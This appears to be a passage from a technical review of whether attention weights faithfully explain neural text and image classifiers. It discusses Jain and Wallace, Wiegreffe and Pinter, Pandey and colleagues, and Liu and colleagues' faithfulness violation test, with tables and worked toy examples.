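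The experiments also suggest that whether a model needs learned attention weights is a poor guide to whether those weights are faithful. Using uniform weights barely reduces performance on AG News or 20 Newsgroups, the two news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside. Yet in Jain and Wallace's LSTM models, attention agreed with gradients much better on AG News than on 20 Newsgroups. It agreed about as well on AG News as on the anaemia records, where uniform weights reduce performance more.

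A practical reply to the argument is that Jain and Wallace were warning against the habit of highlighting the most attended words as those "responsible for" an output. They add that one of them had himself presented attention as a source of interpretability. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, describe the same habit and warn that contextualisation can make it misleading. Their examples of systems that need faithful explanations are one that uses a prisoner's court documents to recommend whether to grant bail, and one that helps doctors diagnose patients from clinical records.

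Someone reading a heatmap cannot see whether a plain average would have given the same answer. If the weights point to the wrong words in a classifier that people actually inspect, those people are misled whether or not the classifier needed its weights. Leaving out datasets where a plain average does as well makes sense for studying whether attention can explain a model that depends on it, but it does not help anyone decide whether to trust a particular heatmap. Taken literally, Wiegreffe and Pinter's phrase even supports the warning, because it means that attention is not an explanation on those datasets.

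The reply also has limits. Among the classification tasks, uniform attention reduced performance most on clinical records, so a failure on film reviews or news is weak evidence about a diagnostic system.

### What each side can conclude

Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments strengthen the practical warning. To find out whether a whole trained model could make the same predictions with different attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model $a$ against the original model $b$ to minimise

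$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

over the training texts. The first term penalises different predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rewards different attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that reward counts.

The table compares models trained only to imitate the predictions ($\lambda = 0$) with the best-scoring models whose attention had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original of more than 0.4, where the maximum is about 0.69.

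| Dataset | Divergence, imitation only | Divergence, attention pushed away | F1, original | F1, attention pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| SST | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| IMDb | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.902 | 0.906 |

F1 stays within 0.01 of the original model's on all four datasets, even on Diabetes, where more extreme changes eventually hurt performance. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different heatmaps. The original heatmap may still be accurate for the original model, since the two models may have reached their answers differently.

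Jain and Wallace's results justify a warning that attention heatmaps do not reliably rank words by influence in LSTM models for classification, inference and question answering. Readers need other evidence before treating a heatmap as such a ranking. Their title, "Attention is not Explanation", claims much more. They tested no transformers and no generation tasks, and attention did considerably better in their context-free models. They are more careful in their discussion, where they call the ability of attention to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder.

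Wiegreffe and Pinter have good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, and that choosing new weights separately for each text exaggerates how freely they can vary. They do not show, or claim to show, that the weights are faithful. They write that the adversarial models should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

Vashishth and colleagues can conclude that their models for inference, question answering and translation depended on attention. In inference and question answering, this is partly because attention was the only route by which the second text could affect the answer. Dependence alone does not show that the weights rank the words correctly in any of the three tasks.

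Experiments cannot settle part of the disagreement, which is about what an explanation should include. Jain and Wallace accept that one output may have several plausible explanations but argue that a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention only needs to provide one.

### Accurate models that attend to the wrong segment

To test whether an accurate model attends to the right place, researchers need a task where they know what the right place is. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, constructed one and called it selective dependence classification. Each input has $m$ segments, and the label depends on exactly one of them, the foreground segment:

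$$L(x_1, \dots, x_m) = g^*(x_{i^*})$$

Its position $i^*$ varies from input to input, and the training data do not include it. The other segments are background, drawn from the same distribution regardless of the label.

The model scores each segment separately, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and classifies the weighted average. The basic version averages the raw segments, so no encoder can move information between them beforehand. The measure of interpretability is the share of inputs in which the foreground segment has the largest weight. In three artificial set-ups with nine segments, the trained models reached 100% accuracy, but the foreground segment had the largest weight in only about 70% of inputs.

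An invented text classifier shows how this can happen. Each three-word text has one word that determines the topic ("goal", "vote" or "recipe") and two fillers such as "the" and "was". The last three columns are polarity scores.

| Word | Attention score | Sport | Politics | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| vote | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| recipe | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any filler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

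In "the goal was", the word "goal" gets a weight of 0.96, and the model predicts sport with a probability of 0.98. In "the recipe was", "the" and "was" get 0.47 each and "recipe" only 0.06, yet the model predicts cooking with the same probability. In effect, it predicts cooking whenever "goal" and "vote" are both absent. The model labels every text correctly, but the topic word has the largest weight for only two of the three topics.

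This model also depends heavily on its attention weights, even though they give a false impression of every text about cooking. Making them uniform after training would let the fillers dominate, so the model would answer "cooking" for every text and be correct about a third of the time if the topics are equally common. A new model could learn such an easy task with uniform weights from the start.

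The weights are correct even here by the lowest standard of faithfulness, which concerns only the vectors entering the attention layer, because the score for cooking comes from the vectors at "the" and "was". But they don't show which word in the text mattered. Replacing "recipe" with "goal" changes the answer, while replacing "was" with another filler changes nothing. Deleting "recipe" would not reveal the problem, because the model still answers "cooking" without it.

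Pandey and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a trained model, which attended to background whenever the input belonged to one of the three labels. A scoring function of the same simple form could have picked out the foreground every time, but training did not produce one. In another set-up, no scoring function of the permitted form could separate foreground from background, and the classifier learned to compensate for the resulting mistakes. They also built a case in which attention was dispensable, because a more powerful classifier could tell the labels apart using a plain average, and the scoring function was still poor after training.

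The gap was smaller with real images. Each input was a mosaic of nine small pictures. One, the foreground picture, showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight came from other categories. The standard model labelled 95.0% of the mosaics correctly but gave the foreground picture the largest weight in only 79.8%, so in at least 15% it gave the right label while attending most to an irrelevant picture. Chance would put the largest weight on the foreground picture 11% of the time, so the weights were informative but not dependable.

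Accuracy did not indicate which model attended better. Replacing softmax with sparsemax raised the share of correctly placed weights to 91.4% but raised accuracy by less than a point. Sharper weights did not always improve placement. A penalty on spread-out attention concentrated the weights but left the share at 80.0%, and sparsemax lost its advantage over softmax (85.5% against 86.2%) when the model averaged processed features instead of raw pictures.

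Pandey and colleagues describe their task as cartoon-like, and its percentages should not be applied to text, where evidence often spans several words. The closest text task is probably question answering where the answer is a single word in the passage. For ordinary image captioning, they could only compare attention with boxes marking the objects that a caption mentions. The 20 image patches with the most attention, out of 196, matched the right box better than 20 random patches did (a cosine of 0.43 against 0.24). Like word alignment in translation, this match is evidence of plausibility.

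### When the heaviest word opposes the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so even weights that rank every word correctly can mislead a reader about the direction of a word's influence. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) show a Yelp review that the model labels negative and that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The numbers below for three of these words are invented. A positive polarity score favours the negative label.

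| Word | Weight | Polarity score | Probability of "negative" after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | −3 | 0.98 |
| horrible | 0.3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| garbage | 0.2 | 4 | 0.41 |

With all three words, the probability of the negative label is 0.62. The weights correctly rank the words by the size of their effect. But a reader who takes the most heavily weighted word as the reason for the negative label will pick "good", the only word that made that label less likely.

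The faithfulness violation test looks for this mistake. It takes the item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring the sign, removes it and measures the change in the probability of the model's original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A violation occurs if $\Delta C$ and the explanation weight have opposite signs. For attention, this means removing the most attended item makes the model more confident in its answer.

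The single-layer classifier with two labels shows why the weight cannot prevent this. If $S$ is the output score in favour of the predicted label, and removing the top position and rescaling the other weights gives $S'$, then

$$S - S' = \frac{\alpha_{\max}}{1-\alpha_{\max}}\,(s_{\text{top}} - S)$$

A violation occurs whenever the most attended position has a polarity score below the weighted average. A larger weight makes the change larger but does not determine its direction.

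Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine datasets covering six tasks: sentiment analysis, topic classification, paraphrase detection, inference, question answering, and visual question answering. For the text tasks, they used LSTM and convolutional encoders with additive or dot-product attention. For visual question answering, they used two models with ordinary attention layers and two transformers. They removed items by deleting them, masking them, and setting their attention to zero, then averaged the results across the three methods.

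The table gives the share of violations and the rank correlation between the size of the explanation weights and the measured effect of the inputs. "Weight × gradient" multiplies each weight by the output's sensitivity to it, so the result can be negative.

| Explanation | Violations, ordinary attention | Violations, transformers | Correlation, ordinary attention | Correlation, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
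| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Weight × gradient, all layers | – | 21.2% | – | 0.43 |

In the transformers, the most attended item opposed the answer almost as often as a random item did. The correlation of 0.36 indicates that the weights still contained some information about the size of an item's effect. The poor result may be partly because these weights, like those in the "Weight × gradient" row, come only from the last attention layer of each transformer.

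The difference between architectures is hard to interpret, because the transformers were tested only on visual question answering, while most of the results for ordinary attention come from text. On that visual task, raw attention had about 40% violations in both LXMERT, a transformer, and BUTD, which uses ordinary attention. The task may therefore account for much of the difference.

Liu and colleagues also separated the contributions of the gradient's size and its sign on three datasets:

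| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 (visual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Violations are most common in visual question answering, where a second input provides the query, and least common on AG News, whose two-topic version Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside because models barely need attention on it. The comparison is rough because one task involves images and the models differ, but it does not support the idea that attention is more faithful whenever its query comes from a question.

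Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation needs to show the direction of influence, but their results only partly support this. Multiplying attention weights by the size of the gradient still produces no negative values, yet it halves the violations on Yelp and cuts them by three quarters on AG News. It can only do this by ranking a different word first. Raw attention therefore fails partly because its weights cannot be negative and partly because it gives the largest weight to a word that does not support the answer.

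The test also counts a rise in confidence of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.3. In a review with plenty of repeated evidence, removing one word may barely change the output, and the direction of such a small change means little. Some of the violations on Yelp and AG News may be changes this small.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that architecture matters. They varied the number of nonlinear layers in text models on Yelp and SST while keeping the task the same, and violations increased with depth for almost every explanation method.
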